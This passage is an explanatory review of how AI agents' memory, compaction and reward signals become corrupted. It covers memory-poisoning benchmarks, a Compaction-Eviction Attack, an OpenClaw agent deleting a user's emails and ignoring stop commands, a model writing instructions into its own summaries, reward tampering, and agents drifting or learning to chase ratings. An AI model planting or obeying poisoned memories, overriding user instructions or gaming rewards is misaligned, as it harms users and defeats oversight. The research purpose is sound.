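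The 98% figure is weak evidence of the models' judgement because these systems save something from every event. A message goes into memory unless the rewriting happens to remove the harmful part. OpenClaw, whose model decides what to save, stored only 8.33% of the plausible facts in MPBench. The two studies used different attacks and models, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the agent can choose not to save anything.

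The systems stored standard prompt injections about as often, but these changed behaviour in later sessions at most 16.7% of the time. The injections were aimed at the current session and rarely matched what the user asked for afterwards.

A-MAC, an existing scheme that decides whether a memory is useful enough to save, admitted 84% of the hostile entries on average. Hostile entries can look useful, as a false address for a colleague does. The strictest policy that Torres and colleagues devised also scores the source of the information and whether the entry could redirect the agent's behaviour. It admitted 15% of hostile entries on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the policy's checklist poorly. They tested the policy only against attackers who did not know about it.

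### Compaction and the deleted emails

A compaction summary is also a write to memory, whether the harness saves it to a file or only puts it at the start of a new context. From then on, the summary may be the agent's only record of what the user asked for. It can mislead the agent by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without permission. Willison, a programmer who covered the case on his weblog, describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it continues. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Accounts of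 the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue's own explanation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, is that the large inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she also told another user she had earlier removed all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The lost instruction alone also cannot explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

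Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation with a similar task. They told an agent running GPT-OSS-120B to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with a prompt that they say matches the one in her case, then sent a message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

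The summaries kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted something in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that had kept it (8%). Losing the instruction clearly made deletions more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most of those sessions.

Restating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because the summaries could also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails, which would conflict with a reminder to wait.

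### Which instructions disappear

The researchers then inserted 15 different constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. On average, the compactors they tested kept the constraints only 17% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini kept more, but its retention rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. Calling a constraint important or putting it near the end of the history helped somewhat. Shorter histories helped more, with about 90% retention in the best case at 10,000 tokens.

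More capable models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked agents to rebuild a program that they could run but whose source code they could not see. Three rules, stated once at the start, prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The compaction prompt explicitly asked for constraints to keep, but summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

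The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped cannot be recovered. Some of the rise may also reflect which runs reached that many compactions, since the GPT models compacted often and dropped the most rules.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions, where the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. That is far higher than 17%, but the studies counted different things. The 81% includes descriptions of the product the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6.2% of these. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that instructions about process were the least likely to survive. Their lower overall figure probably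 also reflects their use of smaller models and the fact that they inserted constraints into unrelated histories.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and may omit rules about what it must not do because it can continue without them. Ordinary performance tests may not reveal this loss. Compacting earlier made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, because the agents could reread their progress in their files, but the rules were only in the context. However, the agents that cheated in these experiments had started cheating before the first compaction, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules caused it.

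Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Governance Decay* (2026) introduces a "Compaction-Eviction Attack", in which hostile content causes the summary to leave out a legitimate constraint. The attacker doesn't need to add a false statement to memory.

Compaction can also add instructions that nobody gave. According to *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an unreleased model had occasionally written instructions into its own summaries during training. In the next context, the model ignored an instruction to disregard the developer but obeyed an ordinary-looking limit on length and tool use. As a result, it gave a short refusal to a medical research task. OpenAI described the behaviour as extremely rare and attributed it partly to a bug.

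One remedy for omissions is to store the user's constraints outside the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and add any constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to the compacted context. The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the material. Because this model receives only the user's messages, it would not process the German customer's letter in a tool result. But if the user pasted the letter into her own message, the model could still record the customer's preference as hers.

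## How stored errors survive and are recalled

A stored error has no effect until recall, when the memory system brings the entry back into the model's context. How long the error lasts depends on which entries the system recalls and what the agent writes down after reading them.

### How a memory returns

Most memory systems retrieve entries by similarity search. The system converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the user's request and returns the few entries closest to it. Some systems also look for matching words. The search ranks entries by how well they fit the request and doesn't check whether they are true, so a false account number for a supplier can rank as high as the real one. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this by planting false records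 of successful work, which the agent later retrieves as experience to learn from.

An entry can also be recalled through a link from another entry. Memora, one of the systems in the MemoryDojo benchmark, links each fact it extracts to an episode, the record of the session the fact came from. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Memora returned 12 facts and 7 linked episodes. Its search had not selected the episode containing the attacker's text, but a link from a harmless fact brought that episode into the agent's context.

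Letta gives the model other memories, called "core" blocks, in every session, whatever the user asks. In one run, Letta wrote a hostile instruction from an email into a core block after session 1, and that block was still the first item of memory the agent received before session 20.

A system can also store an error and fail to return it. Graphiti keeps a record of each session but answers searches with short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, the session record contained the hostile instruction word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned for a later request did not include it.

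### Why an error can lie unused

An entry that can be retrieved only by similarity search stays out of the context until a request resembles it. A false email address for a colleague may go unused for months, until the user next wants to message her. Even then, the search may not retrieve the address, because it returns only a few results and other saved entries about her may rank higher.

Some stored entries do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, or when a later event triggers them. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 cases, showed that filters can admit such entries. For example, one entry might exempt a supplier's invoices from approval, and another might give a new account number for that supplier. A filter that examines each entry separately could reasonably accept both.

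*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das and Wagner, 2026) tested an email assistant with four kinds of memory and found that planted memories could still activate after 100 harmless sessions. Without defences, the attack's success rate reached 85% to 100% against recent models from OpenAI and Google.

This kind of delay makes testing difficult. In an article in Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory, done with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They studied four types of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations of one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions.

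In some attacks, the agent's behaviour also looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack fully developed. A tester who sees odd behaviour fade therefore can't conclude that the attack has failed. The article gives no success rates and names no models or memory designs, so it is evidence that delayed effects occur but not of how common they are.

### Persistence and propagation

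Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can retrieve corrupted content from memory. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed in the session where the agent encountered the corrupted input. In propagation, the agent retrieves a later entry that copies or restates the corrupted content. The memory system may have created that later entry from scratch or by rewriting a harmless one.

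The false metric preference in the Ohio user's profile could return in both ways. It persists if the agent reads that line before answering a question about a bookshelf. If the agent then saves a record that it gave the dimensions in her preferred units, and retrieves that record the next time she asks about furniture, the error has propagated.

Deleting the line from her profile would leave the session record in place. That record might even look like independent evidence for the preference, although both entries come from the same customer's letter. Yang and colleagues suggest that a hostile instruction can look like an established requirement when several entries contain it.

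### Following one planted instruction

MemoryDojo measures these effects over 155 trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of tasks, with a separate session for each task and one memory shared by all sessions. In 93 of them, the agent works in a single domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack) for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after filling the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations.

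The attacker controls part of one tool result, usually in the first session, and does nothing afterwards. The text they add is meant to make the agent do something extra, such as send an email to a certain address, transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel.

Before each session, the memory system retrieves entries that fit the user's request. After the session, it processes a record of the request, the agent's messages and tool calls, the tool results and the final reply. This record excludes the retrieved memories, so a hostile entry isn't copied into new memories just because the agent read it. Its content spreads only if the agent repeats it or acts on it, or if the memory system works it into another entry.

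The benchmark then measures each stage separately. Insertion is the share of runs in which the memory holds any of the hostile content after the first write, whether word for word, paraphrased or in part. Retrieval is the share of later sessions in which the agent receives any of that content. The last two measure behaviour by counting how many later tasks and how many whole trajectories include the action the attacker wanted.

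The table gives the results for the single-domain trajectories. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers had not tuned the hostile text to any memory system.

| Memory system | What a search returns | Stored | Retrieved in later sessions | Acted on, when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Session notes and their linked neighbours | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
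| Memora | Facts and the episodes linked to them | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | Core blocks, past conversations and archived passages | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | Facts about relationships | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved. For A-MEM, that is 0.898 × 0.234, or about 0.21. This calculation matches the measured share for every system in the table, so the agent took the attacker's action only in sessions where it had retrieved some of the hostile content.

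Four of the five systems stored the content almost every time, so differences in storage explain little, but retrieval rates vary much more. A-MEM returns notes that can contain much of a session's text, and Memora adds whole episodes, so both tend to bring back the attacker's words along with useful material. Graphiti stored the content just as often but returned it in only a third of later sessions. Mem0 lost much of the content before storing it, probably because the model that extracts facts from each session didn't classify the instruction as a fact.

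Letta had more affected tasks than Graphiti but fewer affected trajectories, which suggests that the attack failed completely in most of Letta's trajectories and worked repeatedly in the rest. This fits Letta's use of core blocks, since an instruction that gets into a block returns in every session. The comparison is rough because long trajectories count for more in the task figure.

Of the sessions that retrieved hostile content, 60% to 82% retrieved only original entries, depending on the system, and 1% to 8% retrieved only later ones. The rest retrieved both. Later entries therefore appeared in 18% to 40% of these sessions, so removing only the originals could have left the instruction in memory.

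An agent may retrieve an instruction from memory without following it, and whether it acts on the instruction depends partly on the model. In a test with text tuned to each memory system, Graphiti returned the attacker's content to GPT-5.4-mini in 38% of later sessions, but the model took the attacker's action in only 0.3% of tasks. Graphiti had the fewest affected tasks with each of the four models tested, while A-MEM and Memora had consistently high rates.

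MemoryDojo plants instructions to take an extra action, so its rates may not apply to ordinary false facts. An agent has some reason to suspect a note telling it to email a stranger during an unrelated task. It has no such reason to suspect a wrong delivery date, but that error affects only the tasks that depend on the date.

### Competition from other memories

An agent that has worked for months has many more memories than one at the start of a test. In the mixed-domain trajectories, the share of tasks affected fell for four of the five systems between the first 10 sessions after the attack and those more than 30 sessions after it. The share for the fifth, Letta, stayed at about 15%, and Letta still retrieved the hostile content in more than half of sessions.

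When Yang and colleagues filled Letta's memory with ordinary conversations before the attack, it still stored the hostile content 96% of the time, but its retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9% and the attack affected no later tasks. They suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to its core blocks and how it summarised new material.

A-MEM and Memora also retrieved the hostile entry less often with a full memory, by more than 30 percentage points. When they did retrieve it, the agent acted on it about as often as before (roughly 12% of the time), so the ordinary memories seem to have helped by crowding the entry out of the search results rather than by making the agent more sceptical.

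These lower rates can still matter over many tasks. With Memora, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks but affected at least one task in 45.2% of trajectories. Someone who checked a few tasks at random would probably find nothing wrong.

Tests that start with an empty memory may overstate how often an agent recalls a planted entry. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about MINJA, an attack carried out by talking to the agent. MINJA's reported success rates were over 95% for storing the content and 70% for the attack as a whole, but the paper describes the conditions behind them as idealized.

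Filling a memory with ordinary material isn't much of a defence. It may make one bad entry less likely to be recalled, but it may also give the agent more material to misuse. *Remembering More* shuffled the order of an agent's earlier tasks and found that the added risk came mainly from the accumulated content, and much less from its order.

### An ordinary error in a conversation

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a chat assistant gives a wrong answer and later treats it as true. They built 144 dialogues, each with 15 turns of one question and one reply, and placed an error in the assistant's third reply. The errors concerned constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile details and routines.

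A wrong reply can affect later turns because the assistant may save it to memory or because the user may believe it and base the next question on it. To separate these two effects, the researchers wrote a correct and an incorrect version of the reply that differed only in the fact at issue. They ran each dialogue four times, once for each combination of the version given to the memory system and the version given to the model that played the user.

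Y is the rate at which the error appears in a later measurement. The first letter in brackets is what the memory system received and the second is what the simulated user received, with c for the correct reply and e for the error.

- Total effect = Y(e, e) − Y(c, c)
- Effect through memory = Y(e, c) − Y(c, c)
- Effect through the user's questions = Y(c, e) − Y(c, c)
- Interaction = total effect − effect through memory − effect through questions

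The comparison with Y(c, c) matters because the model could make the same mistake on its own. The interaction term was mostly negative or close to zero. Once the error had entered by one route, adding the other made less difference than it did alone, probably because a reply that already contains the error can't get any more wrong.

The total effect on ordinary replies, which is the increase in the share of replies containing the error compared with clean runs, fell quickly. One turn after the error, it was 58.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 64.2 for OLMo3-7B-Instruct. Twelve turns after the error, it was 4.0 and 6.7 points, respectively.

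Traces of the error lasted longer in memory. The researchers checked the memory itself and asked the assistant directly about the fact. One turn after the error, its effect on answers to direct questions was 0.944 for Qwen and 0.767 for OLMo, well above its effect on ordinary replies. The error also raised the ratio of the model's probability for a wrong answer to its probability for a right one, by a factor of about 6.6 per token for Qwen and 3.1 for OLMo. The assistant could therefore stop mentioning the error and still be inclined to repeat it.

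The route through memory had a larger effect on all of these lasting traces than the route through questions. The effect through questions also depended more on whether the user returned to the subject. Errors about preferences lasted longest with Qwen, while errors about plans lasted longest with OLMo.

### Consolidated and episodic memory

The main experiments used a consolidated memory modelled on a system called MemoryBank, which rewrites its account of the user after every turn. Xiao and colleagues compared it with an episodic memory, which stores each turn as a separate entry and retrieves the three that share the most words with the current question. The error gradually disappeared from the consolidated memory as the system rewrote it, but remained at a high level in the episodic memory throughout.

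That comparison measured only whether the memory contained the error. An episodic store that never deletes anything keeps its errors even if it seldom retrieves them, so the result doesn't show that an assistant with episodic memory gives more wrong answers. Consolidation also has a drawback, since rewriting memories can remove information the user needs, as compaction does.

### What repairing the memory achieved

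In another experiment with Qwen and the consolidated memory, the researchers let the error spread for two turns, then restored the memory, the dialogue or both to an uncorrupted state. From then on, they asked the assistant direct questions and averaged the remaining effect.

| What they restored | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| The dialogue history and previous reply | 0.129 | 27.5% |
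| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring the memory removed most of the effect, as expected if memory is the main route. Some of the effect probably remained because the conversation still contained the wrong answer, and the assistant could learn the error again from there. Someone who corrects an agent's memory but leaves the same conversation open may have the same problem.

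This was close to an ideal repair. The researchers intervened almost at once, and they knew three things an ordinary user may not: which fact was wrong, when it had entered and what the uncorrupted state should be.

The study is also limited to dialogues in which the wrong reply had reached the memory and the correct reply had left it clean, 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. Its results therefore describe what happens after a wrong reply is stored, and they can't be used to estimate how often a wrong reply causes lasting trouble. Both models have only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may be better at noticing a contradiction.

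A larger Qwen model simulated the users, constructed the errors and judged the results. When the researchers repeated the judging with a model from another developer, the two judges agreed 91.9% of the time. The second judge found fewer errors overall but the same decline over time. Repeating the judging doesn't test whether the simulated users were realistic, however, and a real person might immediately correct a false claim about their own plans.

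### Why some errors fade and others last

Xiao and colleagues found almost no effect on ordinary replies after 12 turns, while Das and Wagner found that planted memories could still work after 100 sessions. The results differ partly because Xiao and colleagues averaged over ordinary replies, including those in turns where the relevant subject never came up. Das and Wagner tested whether a memory could still activate after 100 harmless sessions, which requires it to remain available throughout but not to influence any of those sessions.

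A stored error clearly has more effect when a later question is relevant to it. One turn after the error, Qwen's memory contained it in every case the study counted, but the effect was 0.944 for a direct question and 0.584 for an ordinary reply. In MemoryDojo, planted instructions affected tasks outside the attacker's chosen domain less often than tasks within it, mainly because the agent was less likely to act on the instructions when working outside that domain. Relevance can't explain all of the decay, though, because the effect also declined for direct questions, which always concerned the error.

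Memory design explains some of the remaining differences in which errors survive and are recalled. When both received the same errors, the consolidated memory lost some that the episodic memory kept. Letta kept returning hostile content long after other systems in the same trajectories had begun to return it less. The memory's contents also matter, since Letta became the most resistant of the five systems once its memory was full of ordinary conversations.

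Lasting errors may also be the ones that somebody designed to return. When Yang and colleagues tuned the hostile text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose by about 2 to 31 percentage points. Careful wording can help an entry survive, but most of the increase in these tests came from what the agent did with the entry after retrieving it. With A-MEM, for example, the retrieval rate rose only from 89.8% to 93.4%, while the agent acted on retrieved content twice as often. With Mem0, by contrast, more of the tuned text got through fact extraction, and the retrieval rate rose from 56.7% to 71.7%.

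An ordinary mistake can last just as long if the agent keeps using it in its work. A false preference about monthly invoices could do damage every month, while a wrong date for a single delivery may stay in the same database for years and never matter again.

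## How inputs change what the agent is trying to achieve

A corrupted input can change an agent's objective as well as its beliefs. The agent that read the invoice email set out to bill a client and ended up also trying to get a copy to an outside address. An input can change the objective in four ways:

1. An instruction in the input replaces the user's task or changes its terms.
2. The agent stores a false preference, which becomes a standing aim in later sessions.
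3. The agent tries to maximise a reward or rating, and the number it receives is wrong.
4. The agent keeps records of past work and learns to pursue whatever once earned a good rating.

### Instructions that change the terms of a task

If an agent treats a stranger's text as instructions from its user, it may abandon the user's task. The user will probably notice, because the work doesn't get done. An instruction that changes only one condition of the task, as the invoice email did, is harder to notice.

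Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments in a codebase could make a coding agent abandon a rule in its standing instructions (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*). The agent worked through 12 programming requests under a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule required it to export raw user records for training other models, under an authorised data agreement, while the comments argued for anonymising the records. Some comments were friendly suggestions from a colleague, and others were compliance notices that cited auditors and possible fines.

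GPT-5 mini followed the rule about raw records without the comments but broke it almost every time with them. Under another rule, which favoured speed over repeated security checks, its violation rate rose during the session and reached 100% by the ninth request. Comments with arguments against privacy or security had little effect on GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, but they led Grok Code Fast 1 to export records without anonymising them.

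Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon a rule more readily when it conflicts with values they acquired in training. Someone with access to the code could exploit this by inventing a security problem. But the comments for more privacy may also have been more believable than those for less, since real auditors often demand more and seldom less. None of the three models was its developer's strongest, and the researchers ran each condition only ten times.

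### Goals and limits kept in memory

The stored note about copying invoices changes the agent's objective each time the agent retrieves it. It can also affect tasks the note's writer didn't anticipate, such as processing a refund or quotation that the agent treats as a kind of invoice.

The objective can also change because something is missing from memory. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested how many of 20 project constraints survived when a model repeatedly summarised a conversation, doing more work between summaries. One constraint was that the client had vetoed a particular database after an accident and wanted a different one. On average, 91% of the constraints survived one round of compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. An agent that has lost the veto will probably return to its usual choice of database, and it has no record that anything is missing. *Governance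 Decay* points out that developers can avoid this loss by putting rules in standing instructions that the harness never compacts.

Some agents keep an explicit list of goals. An appendix to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that plays the video game Pokémon and keeps a primary, secondary and tertiary goal in its context, along with others for exploration and contingencies. Every 100 turns, the harness replaces the record of the agent's actions with a summary, which also stays in the context.

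With this design, a false belief about the game can turn into a goal, a problem known as context poisoning. Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that a character in some town will give it an item it needs. The agent then makes finding the item its primary goal and rereads that goal every turn. A failed search doesn't disprove the belief, because the item could still be in a house the agent hasn't entered. The summary may also repeat the mistake.

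Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviews the agent's play and tries to point out hallucinations. It might detect that the goal conflicts with what is on the screen. But it reads the same context as the first instance, including the false summary, so it may well make the same mistake.

### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward and learns to obtain as much of it as possible. The agent observes the reward as an input but also uses it to measure success. An error in the reward therefore misdirects the agent even if all its other beliefs are correct.

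*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race. The paper also describes a hypothetical household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

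Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, and a true reward between 0 and 1 for each state. To these they add a corruption function C, which determines what the agent sees:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

Here Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s and R̂(s) is the observed reward. In an uncorrupted state the two are equal. In the shower, C turns any true reward into 1. The shower gives the same wrong reading on every visit, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would, and more experience only makes the robot more confident in the wrong reading.

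Suppose a customer service agent can handle a complaint in three ways. The true reward is how well the result serves the customer and the company, and the observed reward is the customer's rating.

| Action | True reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Send instructions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Give an unjustified refund | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the observed reward gives the refund every time and gets a true reward of 0.1 per complaint. An agent that knows the true rewards would get 0.8, so the first agent's regret, which is the difference between the two, is 0.7 per complaint.

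### Why cleverness alone doesn't help

A more intelligent agent can't necessarily work out the true reward from corrupted ratings. Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. In that case, every strategy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst strategy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. In the mirror image of the complaints example, the true rewards are 0.2 for fixing the fault, 0.4 for sending instructions and 0.9 for the refund. The observed rewards are still 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, so the agent can't tell which world it is in and must behave the same way in both.

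An agent that always gives the refund has a regret of 0.7 in the original world and 0 in the mirror world. For an agent that always fixes the fault, these values are swapped. Whatever the agent does, its regrets in the two worlds add up to 0.7, so the best it can do is limit the regret to 0.35 in each, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the refund and the repair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about forged permissions works in a similar way.

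The premise is extreme because it allows for a world in which the ratings for fixing a fault are backwards. A company would normally know more than the premise assumes. Everitt and colleagues show that, even with some reasonable extra knowledge, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that many states offer a high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there.

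An agent that aims for the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it can also end up choosing a corrupt state. If it has no way to find out which states are corrupt, it settles on whichever state seems most likely to be good.

### Independent evidence and less than full maximisation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from being in it. Everitt and colleagues propose giving the agent evidence about a state from other sources. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful, or learn what people value from stories.

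If at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, because most of those 2q or more readings must be correct. In the complaints example, suppose that at most one source of ratings is faulty. If a second source rated the refund 0.1, the agent would know that one of the ratings was wrong, but not which one. A third source, or a single audit that the company knew to be sound, would let the agent identify the correct rating.

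The majority is reliable only if the sources don't share the same fault. For example, three customers who received unjustified refunds would probably all give high ratings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source is wrong in a consistent way.

If no better evidence is available, the agent can maximise less aggressively. A quantilising agent chooses at random among the options whose observed reward exceeds some threshold. If the customer service agent picks at random between the two highest-rated actions, it gives the refund half the time and fixes the fault half the time, for an average true reward of (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45. This is better than the 0.1 it would get by always giving the refund, but worse than the 0.8 it would get by always fixing the fault.

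Choosing at random among all three actions would do slightly better, with an average of 0.5. Quantilising works poorly when one option in three is corrupt, and best when good options are common and corrupt ones are rare. Everitt and colleagues calculate that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, an agent that chooses among states with an observed reward of about 0.97 or more has an average regret of at most about 0.06. This result depends on plentiful rewards and free movement, which real tasks often lack.

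The agent also has to choose among outcomes, rather than among ways of reaching the same one. If it has 99 ways to give an unjustified refund and one way to fix the fault, picking an action at random will nearly always lead to a refund.

### Tampering and the delusion box

The agents described so far come across a faulty reward, but a more capable agent might create one. Suppose a program scores a cleaning robot on pictures from a camera. The robot could tamper with the reward function by rewriting the program to give every picture full marks. It could also tamper with the function's inputs by holding a photograph of a clean room in front of the camera. Locking the program would prevent the first kind of tampering but not the second, because the program would still be working as designed when it scored the photograph.

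In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied input tampering through a thought experiment about a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use it.

If a reinforcement-learning agent had access to a box that could change its reward, it would use the box to set its reward permanently to 1. It wouldn't know at first that the box exists, but it would use it by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. That threshold is about 0.83 for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box, and 0.5 for an agent that expects 0.

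An agent with a fixed goal defined by what it observes would also use the box, because it could give itself the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to make them predictable. Both would blind themselves to the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to fake only its reward. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it has made up.

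Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified version of this setting, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because an agent with new code would no longer program the box to give the maximum reward. So the same agent would tamper with its inputs, protect its reward function, and have a reason to resist a developer who tried to repair it.

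These informal arguments concern idealised agents with unlimited computing power and don't predict how a current language model will behave. They suggest that an objective defined by observations is fragile. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours defining the objective in terms of the agent's model of the world instead. If a robot's objective is for its model to show a clean room, it gains nothing from holding up a photograph of one, because its model still shows the real room as dirty. The drawback is that the model has to be accurate, and the paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The robot would no longer fool itself, but somebody else could still fool it by putting the photograph there.

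### Learning from what people once rated well

A memory of past actions and the feedback they received can be enough to make a language-model agent start pursuing high ratings, even if nobody trained or asked it to. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study such agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* as part of what they call misevolution, in which an agent that improves itself through experience changes in a harmful way that nobody intended.

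One study used 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent records of earlier actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback earlier but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely when it had no records.

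Shao and colleagues designed the records to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also ran a simulation in which the records accumulated on their own, as an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct handled 100 rounds of customer service. The researchers tested the agent on 10 requests after every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

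The rating in that case accurately recorded the customer's opinion. The mistake was treating that opinion as a measure of good service. This mistake is harder to detect than the false invoice preference because someone who checked the agent's memory for false statements would find none.

Records can also affect behaviour that has little to do with the original tasks. In another experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and saved the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience and don't consider whether it applies. When they told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average rate of unsafe choices in the feedback cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%,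 and the coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

A self-improving agent can also retrain its own model, and deleting a memory entry can't undo a harmful change made this way. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training on one model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

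### How often agents drift from their goals

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the objective in its instructions over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, developed a test for it in which an agent manages a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit, while news and messages from stakeholders push the agent toward a conflicting one, such as reducing emissions. The researchers warned that the simulation was too simple to test the best models of the time, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted.

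*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Its drift score runs from 0 to 1, and for a fully invested fund it equals the share of money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 steps of pressure, but every newer model scored zero apart from minor fluctuations.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Each model received the history of a run by GPT-4o mini and continued it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason before they answer, usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in their instructions.

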